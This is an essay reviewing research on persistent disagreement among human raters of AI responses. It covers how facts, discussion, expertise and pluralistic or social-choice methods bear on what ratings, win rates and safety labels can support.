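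To detect different factual beliefs, a developer could ask raters to forecast what would happen to patients who read each answer. Suppose raters who choose answer A expect 5 per cent of A's readers to abandon treatment, while raters who choose answer B expect 30 per cent of A's readers to do so. These forecasts may explain the choices, or raters may have adjusted their forecasts to justify choices they had already made. Collecting the forecasts first would reduce this problem. The developer could also tell a random half of the raters to assume that 5 per cent of patients will abandon treatment whichever answer they read. If the split disappeared in that half and persisted in the other, different beliefs about how many patients would abandon treatment would be the likely cause.

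A developer who attributes a disagreement to values should also look for evidence that the raters hold those values. Li and colleagues collected some by giving their raters questionnaires on values, morality and empathy, and asking about age, politics and education. These traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in harm scores, or about 7 per cent when the researchers allowed traits to combine. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. As Li and colleagues note, most of the variation was between prompts, so traits could not have explained much of the total. A fairer test would measure how much of the disagreement about a single prompt the traits explain.

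Such a correlation would still need interpretation. In PluriHarms, more educated raters gave lower harm scores. Perhaps they worried less about the harms, or knew that much of the information was already in any good library. To find out, a developer would have to ask the raters what they thought would happen if an AI system answered the prompt.

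## Whether facts, discussion and expertise make raters agree

If enough experience, information and reflection would bring all judges to agree, then giving raters a little more of each should usually bring them somewhat closer together. Researchers can test that prediction, but an hour's discussion or a medical degree falls far short of ideal conditions, so continued disagreement does not refute the convergence claim. Greater agreement is also ambiguous, because the raters may have learned something, or they may have given in, copied one another or adopted a common rule.

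### Correcting the facts

The most direct test is to correct a false belief and then measure the attitude that seemed to rest on it. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues surveyed Americans online and gave a random part of the sample accurate information about income inequality and taxes. People who received it became much more concerned about inequality, but their views on taxes and benefits barely changed. The exception was the estate tax, for which support doubled when respondents learned how few estates pay it.

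Presumably many people had opposed the estate tax because they thought ordinary families paid it. The other results are harder to interpret. Someone who now worries about inequality but still opposes higher taxes may value low taxes for their own sake, or may expect the government to waste the money. Kuziemko and colleagues found that low trust in government partly explained why the effect was small. An attitude that doesn't change after one correction may therefore still depend on another factual belief.

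Facts can also change people's attitudes without making them agree. If facts raise support for a tax from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree rises from 32 to 48 per cent. Similarly, a fact that moved ten raters from A to B would turn the 60–40 split into an even one.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested how giving raters more context about an item affects their judgments. They asked crowd workers to rate how toxic 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were, and how similar the two words were in each of 50 pairs. Each worker marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range meant that the worker was unsure, while ranges in different places on the scale meant that workers disagreed. Some workers saw only the comment, and others also saw the comment it replied to. For the word pairs, the extra context was a sentence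 using each word.

Context narrowed the workers' ranges by about 26 per cent on the five most ambiguous comments and by about 21 per cent on the five most ambiguous word pairs. But across all 50 items, average disagreement rose by 3.5 per cent for comments and 2.1 per cent for word pairs. Neither rise was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, so context may have had no effect on disagreement. Still, a rise is plausible because, as Chen and Zhang suggest, context can bring out differences over what counts as toxic. Suppose raters learn that the ill user has asked twice for plain figures. One who was unsure may settle on A, while another, who thinks frightened people seldom mean such requests, settles on B, so that both are more certain but disagree more than before.

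### Talking it over

Chen and Zhang also tested discussion indirectly. A separate set of workers met in an online chat room in twos and threes, discussed items they disagreed on, and proposed a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers then gave new raters these guidelines, five for the comments and six for the word pairs. On the five most disputed comments, disagreement was 11 per cent lower than among raters without the guidelines, and on the five most disputed word pairs it was 22 per cent lower. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect.

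Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since items chosen for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. The context condition is a partial check on this, because workers there rated the same disputed items and their disagreement did not fall significantly. But context may itself have increased disagreement and hidden such a fall.

A more basic problem is that the new raters had not discussed anything. One of their guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." A rater who follows it has learned how the researchers want "toxic" used, but may still think a vicious remark about a policy does harm. A developer could end the split over A and B the same way, by telling raters that the better answer gives the odds first. All 100 would then choose A, including the 40 who still thought B was better for the patient.

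In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, which official guidelines could settle. After workers had judged the cases, the researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter in each. Each group discussed its case in writing for two rounds, and then every member privately chose one of the two labels or declared the case irresolvable. A case counted as resolved only if all members chose the same label. The analysis covered 308 groups, about a third of which had lost a member, leaving one person on each side.

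On sentences with a known answer, workers who took part in discussion became more accurate. Workers who only reconsidered their answers did not, and neither did workers who saw that others disagreed but never heard why, although each of these comparison groups had only about 25 people. Exchanging reasons seems to have caused the improvement. *Cicero* (2019) reported a similar result a year later, when having workers argue back and forth raised their accuracy on the same kind of task by 16.7 percentage points. Discussion can evidently bring people to agree on the right answer when there is one and someone in the group can point to it.

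Disputes that workers attributed to personal taste were much harder to settle. In Schaekermann and colleagues' statistical model, when everyone in a group gave this explanation, the group's odds of resolving the case were about one ninth those of a similar group in which nobody did. When everyone cited vague definitions, the odds were a little under a quarter of those of a similar group in which nobody did, and the same was true of contradictory evidence. But workers chose these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had just failed to agree about it.

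Two other facts make the resolved cases harder to interpret. Groups were more likely to reach agreement when one member did most of the writing than when members contributed equally. On sentences with a known answer, these lopsided groups were also more likely to agree on the correct label, so the member who wrote most was probably often right. With A and B there is no answer key, so nobody could tell whether that member had better judgment or simply wrote more. The researchers also gave the workers a small financial reason to agree by offering each of them 50 cents for every disputed case in which the whole group chose the expert's answer.

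In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements over social and political issues, which are closer to questions of value than sarcasm or a person's place of death. They trained an AI mediator to read participants' opinions, draft a statement of what the group had in common, and revise it after participants criticised it. The 5,734 participants often changed their views afterwards and moved towards a shared position. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. Disagreement fell after mediated discussion but not after unmediated discussion, and the same pattern appeared in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's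 population.

People can endorse a common statement without agreeing about the case that divided them, as Hume's critics did when they all praised elegance. In this study, however, participants also changed their own positions. They cannot simply have been following the crowd, because Tessler et al. found that sharing opinions alone left groups as divided as before. But the AI system's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, and were no better at including the minority's. A fluent account of the majority view might persuade people whatever the view's merits. Researchers could test this by giving some groups an equally well-written account of the minority view. If those groups moved towards the minority, the writing would probably explain much of the convergence.

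Little research has followed up these results. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, finds relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks.

### Three psychiatrists

Expertise might produce agreement where discussion fails, since experts have years of relevant experience. Jafari and colleagues tested this with the three psychiatrists whose poor reliability was described earlier. Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages from users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, giving 360 responses. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone and scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it. In interviews afterwards, they explained how they had judged the responses.

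The experts tended to differ in the same direction, so their differences did not cancel out as random ones mostly would. Expert A's average score was 4.19, Expert B's was 3.76 and Expert C's was 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent. They differed most on whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system. On this criterion, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

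Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists diverged most over suicide and self-harm, but their table shows marginally more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations, so it would be more accurate to include psychosis. On responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrists' scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67, so the gap is noticeable but not enormous.

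In the interviews, each expert described a different priority. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because these decide whether a person goes on to seek help. C stressed culture and the user's circumstances. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagree about what a good response is, and that more training or discussion would not remove this disagreement.

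### Whether the psychiatrists disagreed about values

The dispute over the limits of AI best supports this conclusion. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both could see whether a response included the reminder, so they disagreed about whether it should, not about what the response said.

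However, C's reason for requiring explicit reminders was partly a prediction. Nobody knows how isolated a user is, whom they might consult or what they will do next, and C thought all of this affected the risk. B's view rested on the prediction that someone who gets a cold reply will close the chat and not try again. A worried that a reassuring reply might delay treatment for years. The psychiatrists could not see how the responses affected anyone, because the users were invented. If a trial showed that explicit reminders drove isolated people away, C might drop the requirement without any change in values.

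They may also have had different patients in mind. B pointed out that the same response could help one patient and harm another, and said of the reader, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who share all their values can still give different scores if they picture different patients.

The psychiatrists' scores suggest that they disagreed about facts. One of the eight criteria was how likely a user was to act on harmful content. This is a prediction, so raters who disagree about it hold different beliefs about the facts. The psychiatrists' reliability on this criterion was 0.161, the second lowest of the eight. However, their scores for the likelihood of harm rise and fall almost exactly with their scores for its severity, so they may have recorded a single impression of danger for both.

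Disagreement about consequences would also explain why suicide divided them so much. A meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found that clinicians predict suicide only slightly better than chance, and experts' expectations can differ most when they know least about what will happen. The researchers favor different tolerances for risk as the explanation, which may be right, but their data fit both.

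The panel had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the study cannot separate the effects of the outlook from those of the person. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study did not measure how consistently each would score the same response. The psychiatrists explained their scores in interviews afterwards, and the researchers read those interviews to explain patterns they had already found. Low reliability can also come from a rater who hardly distinguishes between responses, such as C, whose row of 2s could not match anyone's ranking of them.

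Even the description of C is uncertain, because the researchers say in one place that 5 was the best score on every criterion and in another that a higher harm score meant more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging over 4.7. The researchers say C found the responses both dangerous and inadequate, which fits if 5 meant most harmful. If 5 meant best, C found them unusually safe, which doesn't fit the idea that one strict outlook explains all of C's scores.

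Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more experts. It shows that trained people with a shared scoring guide can keep disagreeing in the same direction. To test whether values explain the disagreement, researchers could describe the same user to every psychiatrist, ask for predictions, and then tell them what happened. If A and C expected the same outcomes and still differed over the reminder, the case that values explain their disagreement would be much stronger.

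### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers are perhaps the nearest thing to experts on value, and they have spent more time than most people trying to make their judgements coherent. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this protects them from irrelevant influences. They gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one, and varied the order of the cases. In another problem, they described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost.

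Order and wording affected the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Encouraging participants to pause and think about other versions of the case did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected.

These results concern consistency more than agreement, but the two are connected. If two philosophers disagree because they met the same cases in a different order, their disagreement is not evidence about value. Agreement would be suspect for the same reason if everyone had met the cases in the same order, for example in the same textbook. Someone who believes in convergence can reply that a person whose verdict depends on order has not reflected well enough. That may be true, but then a career spent reflecting on ethics does not guarantee reflecting well enough. The experiment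 also used hard and artificial cases, so it does not show whether philosophers judge more consistently on questions they care about in their own lives.

### Asking which value is wiser

The studies so far count how many people agree in their judgment of an item. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead ask people which of two values is wiser. They use the answers to build a "moral graph", in which arrows point from less wise values to wiser ones.

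In the trial, 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, each first picked one of three questions that an AI system might receive. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and a user who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. A chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 then asked each participant what the system should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. It summarised the result on a "values card". One card might describe looking for ways to help a person make their own decision, and another, finding someone with more life experience to guide them.

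GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which an imaginary person moves from one of the collected values to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, they add an arrow between the two values to the graph.

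In the case of A and B, one card might be about telling patients what they need to know to plan, another about keeping them from despair, and a third about finding out how much a patient wants to hear. If most people thought that someone who moved from either of the first two to the third had become wiser, the third would rank highest in the graph. The system would then ask the patient before giving the odds, and both the 60 and the 40 might be content.

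The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Only one small group of arrows formed a circle, in which participants judged each value wiser than the one before. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 89 per cent thought their own value was in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with relevant experience rose to the top. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages, in which support passes along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgements. On the abortion question, the most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

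### Whether agreement on the graph shows learning

The number of arrows is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Five hundred participants reading three stories each make 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. Under the majority rule, eight votes out of 15 are enough to produce an arrow, and raters who tossed coins would reach that about half the time. The graph would show the arrow but not the seven dissenting votes. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants overwhelmingly agreed about the direction of these changes, but a reader would need the votes to check how far that holds for any particular arrow.

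A larger difficulty is that GPT-4 chose which changes the stories described and was instructed to make each one look like a gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably make the opposite change look wise too. For example, a story could show a frank doctor learning that some patients need time, or a gentle doctor learning that patients were making plans for years they did not have. The scarcity of circles is also less impressive if one language model chose the direction of the stories, since a consistent bias in the model could keep the arrows from forming them. Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias as a limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people.

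As a simple experiment, researchers could write two equally persuasive stories for each pair of values, one in each direction, and show each participant one of them at random. If most participants approved of the change whichever story they saw, the arrows would reflect the storytelling. If most approved of the change in one direction and rejected it in the other, their agreement would be stronger evidence about the values themselves.

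Even then, the raters might not agree on the hard part. Almost anyone will grant that a value which balances candour with comfort is wiser than one which ignores comfort. The raters disagreed about how much each should count when a system cannot fully provide both, and a card that recommends balance may not settle that. The researchers reply that many conflicts of value are only apparent, because people are defending slogans or thinking of different situations. This is plausible for some disputes about abortion, and their interviews seem a good way to find out. They left out the conflicts they could not reconcile, which they put at about 4 per cent, but this low share comes from a process designed to find reconciling values.

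The claim about experience rests on a single example. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant had considered or had an abortion, and these produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy", the value that rose in the ranking, was the most common, but it appeared in only 22 per cent of the conversations (about 13), so most of these women named something else.

In the trial, 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. But people can learn what others value without learning what is valuable. The participants judged changes that imaginary people had gone through, mostly without having experienced those changes themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to replace the invented stories with accounts of changes that users have really made. That would bring the method closer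 to Mill's test, but a user's approval might not show that the change was good, since Paul's vampires would also approve of becoming vampires.

### Trying both options

The convergence claim is largely about what people would think after living with the consequences of both options. None of these studies gave raters that experience. Crowd workers read comments, psychiatrists read replies to invented users, and philosophers read trolley problems.

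Such a study is impossible for news that a patient can hear only once, but people can make many choices about AI systems more than once. Suppose 200 people use a blunt writing assistant for a month and a gentle one for another month, with half starting with the blunt one and half with the gentle one. They say beforehand which assistant they expect to be better and why, then judge again at the end. Another 200 people only read samples from each assistant and judge them twice, two months apart. If the users' split went from 60–40 to 85–15 while the readers' split stayed the same, experience would have brought the users closer to agreement.

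The researchers would then need to look at the order in which people used the assistants. If most people ended up favouring whichever assistant they had used last, habit would explain the result better than learning. If the order made no difference, and the people who changed their minds could point to something they had wrongly predicted, such as how often blunt criticism improved a draft, learning would be the better explanation. If the users stayed at 60–40 after making the same predictions and seeing them come true, this would be direct evidence that people can try both options, learn all there is to learn about the results, and still disagree about which is better.

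## What claims divergent ratings can support

Raters who persistently disagree can still provide good evidence, as long as the developer claims no more than their ratings support. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on representing varied preferences and hold that any such claim must state whose preferences define success. A developer comparing A and B can make two claims that fall between "most raters prefer A" and "A is better": that A is acceptable to most raters, or that A is better by the standards of a particular group, such as palliative care nurses.

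| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| This rater prefers A | The rater's own choices, repeated in different wordings and screen orders | None |
| Most raters prefer A | A count, and a representative sample if the claim is about a wider public | None, while A keeps its majority |
| A is acceptable to most raters | A separate yes-or-no judgement of each answer | Often none, since people who prefer B may accept A |
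| A is better by a stated standard | A test of that standard, such as readers' recall of the odds | None, unless people dispute the test |
| A is better by the standards of G | Evidence of who belongs to G, what they value and how A and B measure up | Serious if the disagreement is within G |
| A is better | A reason, besides the votes, to think that raters' judgements follow what is better | Serious, unless something explains why one side is wrong |

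A forced choice between two answers cannot show whether raters find either one acceptable. Suppose the 100 raters judge each answer separately, and 65 accept A while 95 accept B. Sixty may still prefer A, with most of them also accepting B. A developer who needs one answer for every patient might then reasonably choose B. However, raters need to be asked whether an answer is acceptable for a particular use, since they might tolerate an answer from a free chatbot that they would not accept from a doctor.

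The claim that answer A is "better by the standards of palliative care nurses" also differs from the claim that "most of these nurses prefer A", because nurses can misapply their own standards, especially when tired. To support the claim about standards, a developer would ask the nurses what they look for, check those criteria against their judgements of other answers, and let them correct choices they no longer stand by.

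Data pooled across everyone may be useless for a claim about one group. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, one group chooses an option 80 per cent of the time and a second group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time. A system that predicts the reverse gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Dividing people into smaller groups creates a different problem, because each group contains fewer respondents.

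### Whether both sides can be right

Relativists think "A is better" refers to an unstated standard. If they are right, this would explain why some disagreements seem to involve no mistake. In *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement*, Pop (2013) calls a disagreement faultless if neither side seems to have made a mistake, so that both may rationally keep their views after discovering that they differ. In Pop's example, if two people stand outside Columbia University's philosophy department and one denies that it is there, the other will suspect bad eyesight or drugs, but nobody suspects such things when two people disagree about whether snails are tasty.

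It is hard to see how such a disagreement is possible. If one rater truly says that A is better and another truly says that it is not, they seem to contradict each other and yet both be right. On the simplest relativist reading, the first means "better by my standard" and the second means "not better by mine", so they don't contradict each other. But they don't disagree either, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Pop rejects this reading because it eliminates the disagreement it was supposed to explain.

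Rast would accept that result for ice cream, where he thinks there was never a real disagreement. It is less attractive for A and B if the raters are choosing what the system should tell everyone. A relativist can answer that the raters still disagree in attitude, since the system cannot follow both policies, but their dispute is then no longer about whether "A is better" is true.

Some relativists instead hold that both raters are discussing the same claim, and that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. The claim is true by the standards of the 60 and false by those of the 40, and no single assessor can accept both sides. Pop doubts that this view explains why people argue. People usually assert something so that everyone in the conversation will accept it. A rater who knows a claim is false by your standards has no obvious reason to press you to accept it.

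Pop's own account is non-cognitivist. She thinks that evaluations rooted in a person's sensibilities express something like plans, and that people exchange them to arrive at a shared plan. On this view, the 60 raters plan for patients to get frank answers, and the other 40 plan for them to get gentle ones. Neither plan has to involve a mistake, but nobody can adopt both.

This explains the dispute well, but it does not settle whether the dispute is faultless. Pop's case for faultlessness relies on the lack of any established method for showing who is right. A realist will say that an error nobody can demonstrate is still an error, as it was when Joan and John got different results from the same calculation. Pop herself thinks that someone who approves of torture for fun is simply wrong, and she leaves open where the boundary between faultless and mistaken evaluations lies. The votes cannot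 locate it, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether it is faultless or the 40 are mistaken. If the split is faultless, the 60 votes support at most the claim that A is better by the standards of the 60.

### When most people accept more than one answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the separate judgements that a claim of acceptability requires. They used 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussion, such as religion, language and work, each with three AI-written responses. Three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79 per cent) had more than one response that at least two of the three participants accepted.

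Chua and colleagues argue that a developer who keeps only the top response discards others that are valid within different cultural, historical or religious frames. But their participants were generous. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or about 65 per cent. Suppose that each participant had instead tossed a weighted coin that came up "acceptable" 65 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response is

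0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

and the chance that at least two of the three responses pass this test is

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81.

Coin flips would therefore have produced more than one majority-accepted response on about 81 per cent of prompts. The comparison hardly changes if all three participants must accept a response. More than one response met that stricter threshold on 21.5 per cent of prompts, and coin flips would have given about 18 per cent.

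Although the participants were not tossing coins, the calculation shows that a general readiness to accept responses is enough to produce the 79 per cent. The figure is therefore good evidence that the responses were widely acceptable, but it is not evidence that participants held distinct value frameworks. To find such frameworks, researchers would have to show that the same people accept the same kinds of response across many prompts, or that people from different backgrounds accept different kinds. With only 20 participants, Chua and colleagues sensibly did not use background to predict preferences.

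The written reasons are more informative, but they do not always point to a conflict of values. On one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical response, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A person can like both responses for different qualities. In the researchers' opening example, 1957 and 1963 are both acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. People who accept both dates may simply have noticed that the question is ambiguous.

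Chua and colleagues also found that keeping one winner per prompt made the first response look dominant. Response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. However, 44 prompts had no unique winner, so some rule had to break the ties. If acceptances had been random at each response's actual rate, and every tie had gone to the earlier letter, A would have won about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14. A's apparent dominance may therefore be due more to tie-breaking than to raters' judgements. Even so, the result illustrates a problem with keeping single winners, because training on them teaches a reward model to score one of several equally acceptable responses above the others.

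### Better judges, or a record of their differences

A developer who thinks one answer is right can keep a single target and try to improve the judges by correcting their facts and giving them practice and time. This is sensible for a drug dose. But with A and B, the developer will eventually face raters who have had all the help available and still disagree. Dismissing the dissenters as unready just because they dissent would be circular, as it would be to disqualify Mill's lapsed poetry readers for their choice alone.

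Another approach is to stop looking for a single target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a system can reflect a range of views. An Overton-pluralistic system presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable system follows whatever perspective the user specifies, within limits. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a given population would.

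These kinds of pluralism suit different tasks. If a medical student asks how to break bad news, a system could usefully explain the case for candour and the case for comfort. But its reply to a patient cannot open with both the odds and the consolation. Matching the distribution would mean giving frank answers to a random 60 per cent of patients, whatever each patient wanted. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distribution matching mainly for simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey. Steering seems best for the patient, who can say which kind of answer they want.

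All three still require the developer to judge which views should be included. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and developers may add restrictions such as safety. A cruel answer could meet this definition by being popular, so the developer would have to exclude it on other grounds. Steering also requires the developer to set limits. Most people would let a patient ask the system to be gentle, but they may disagree about whether it should obey a patient who asks it to make the odds sound better than they are. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems, along with the risks of false balance and of stereotyping the groups whose views a system adopts.

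### Fair procedures and the standards of a role

People who disagree about an answer may still agree on how to choose one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) treats combining feedback as a collective decision to which voting theory applies. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a related "fair process" view, in which a system can count as aligned if the people affected consider the procedure behind it legitimate, even though they still disagree about values. The 40 might accept frank answers if they saw the procedure as legitimate, as voters accept a government they opposed.

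People also disagree about which procedures are fair, and the choice of procedure can decide the result. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Each argument in the framework represents one individual's perspective, so nobody can win by adding up small benefits to many people. Suppose again that frank answers make 60 patients better off by 2 units each and 40 worse off by 2.5. Frank answers win under Lewis's sum. Gentle answers win under a simple version of contractualism that compares individual complaints by size, because a loss of 2.5 outweighs a forgone gain of 2.

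*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a more formal difficulty, citing impossibility results like those of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions. People can still decide fairly, but they have to give up one of the conditions and may disagree about which. Majority rule satisfies all the conditions when the only options are A and B, but the 40 could still object that a bare majority should not settle how doctors or machines speak to the dying.

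Even a procedure that everyone accepts leaves other problems. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* points out that a system may still optimise a poor measure, and that the people affected may know too little to oversee it. A fair vote for A would also be no evidence that A is better, as with the vote of Coyne's small legislature. *Against Coercion* proposes a different kind of social contract, between humans and AI systems, but it offers no way to decide between disagreeing raters.

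Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their role instead of with preferences. They observe that raters usually apply a standard such as harmlessness rather than report what they would want as users, so a system can learn that standard from the raters' choices. On this view, the developer should first ask what a good assistant owes a seriously ill person. Perhaps a good assistant finds out how much the patient wants to know, in which case A and B are both premature.

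This is an improvement where a role has settled standards, but people who share a role can disagree about what it requires, as the three psychiatrists did about reminding users that a reply comes from an AI. The role of AI assistant is much newer than that of psychiatrist, and people agree less about what it requires.

### Keeping disagreement for what it can teach

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give a reason to preserve disagreement even when a question has only one right answer. People with different experience notice different evidence, and hearing a dissenter can lead the majority to examine an assumption. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. A majority label can hide the judgements of the people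 who understood what a post meant.

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step in development that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Majority voting, recruiting too narrow a group, and publishing only the pooled labels can all do this. Belonging to a marginalised group does not guarantee the relevant knowledge, so a developer has to look for insight as well as demographic variety. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting people's justifications along with their verdicts, and considering who sees whose opinions and when. They accept that disagreement takes time and can make communication harder.

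*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with users. When a user makes a contested claim about values, the system should not hide the conflict by agreeing. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them.

The case for preserving disagreement is strongest while people can still learn from it. If the 60 and the 40 have heard each other's reasons, agree on the facts and have nothing to add, a developer learns little by prolonging the discussion. Later developers could still see from the record that the label was contested. But the system must reply to the next patient, and the record doesn't determine what it should say. The developer also has to decide which disagreements are relevant, and people who disagree about A and B may disagree about that too.

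### Who chooses the raters and the rule

Suppose that 70 per cent of nurses choose A over B, but only 45 per cent of patients' relatives do. With equal numbers of each, A wins with 57.5 per cent. If relatives outnumber nurses by more than four to one, B wins. The ratings establish what each group prefers, but not how much weight each group's views should get, or whether former patients' views should get more than either. They also do not establish which voting rule to use when the Borda count and a head-to-head majority pick different winners.

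The developer could also ask people to vote on how to count votes and who may take part. Suppose 60 people want a simple majority to decide and 40 want a two-thirds majority. The simple-majority rule would pass under a simple majority but fail under a two-thirds requirement, so the developer needs a counting rule to settle the vote that was meant to supply one. A further vote on how to count this one would raise the same question, as would a vote on who may take part.

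*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) finds a version of this problem in systems that represent many views. Their outputs may be varied even though someone else chose the categories, the evidence and the method of aggregation. The paper contrasts this with procedural pluralism, in which people share authority over those choices and can appeal against them. This would probably expose some bad choices, but someone would still have to decide whose appeals to hear.

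Whether the regress is vicious depends on the claim. It is not vicious if the claim is that A is better given certain assumptions, which other people can dispute. Like Dewey's chemist with the thermometer, a developer can assume for now that nurses' judgements deserve extra weight, state that assumption, and revise it if nurses turn out to predict patients' responses badly.

An argument from ratings is circular when it assumes the contested value it is meant to support. A developer who admires candour may choose raters known for plain speaking, find that they prefer A, and take this as confirmation that candour matters more than comfort. This check cannot fail, so its result is no evidence for the claim. The claim that ratings alone confirm "A is better" also leads to a vicious regress. The ratings favour A only relative to a pool of raters and a rule for combining their ratings, and justifying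 those choices with further ratings would require another pool and rule.

Some results hardly depend on the choice of rater pool or voting rule. Nurses and relatives would both reject an answer with the wrong drug dose, and any ordinary voting rule would produce the same result. A developer can recompute a result with several defensible pools and rules and report whether it changes. If it doesn't change, it may still be wrong, since raters in every pool can share a prejudice, but the developer doesn't have to decide which pool or rule is best. With A and B, the result does change, so someone has to defend a choice.

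### What a win rate or a safety label licenses

A win rate of 60 per cent supports only the claim that a particular group of raters preferred one system's answers to another's 60 per cent of the time on a particular set of prompts. It does not show that the first system is better for most users. That system might win 60 per cent of votes on every prompt, or it might win every vote on 60 per cent of the prompts and lose every vote on the rest. In the second case, users who mostly ask the kinds of question it loses on should choose the other system. Developers should therefore report results by type of prompt and group of raters. If they also ask raters whether each answer is acceptable, they can distinguish a system that loses narrowly from one that gives answers people reject.

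Safety labels need more care because "harmful" sounds like a description of the response. If three of five raters apply the label, the developer has evidence that a majority of similar raters would call the response harmful under the same instructions. A model that matches such labels 90 per cent of the time predicts majorities well. Its errors may be borderline cases on which people also disagree, or clear dangers that it missed. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these, but scoring contested and uncontested items separately would help to do so.

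Even when most raters judge a response harmless, releasing it is not always reasonable. If one of five raters recognises a dangerous instruction that the others do not understand, the developer should investigate instead of outvoting that rater. If the raters disagree about values, the developer has to decide how much objection is enough to withhold the response. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to release a harmful response and how bad it would be to withhold a useful one, and counting raters does not determine either.

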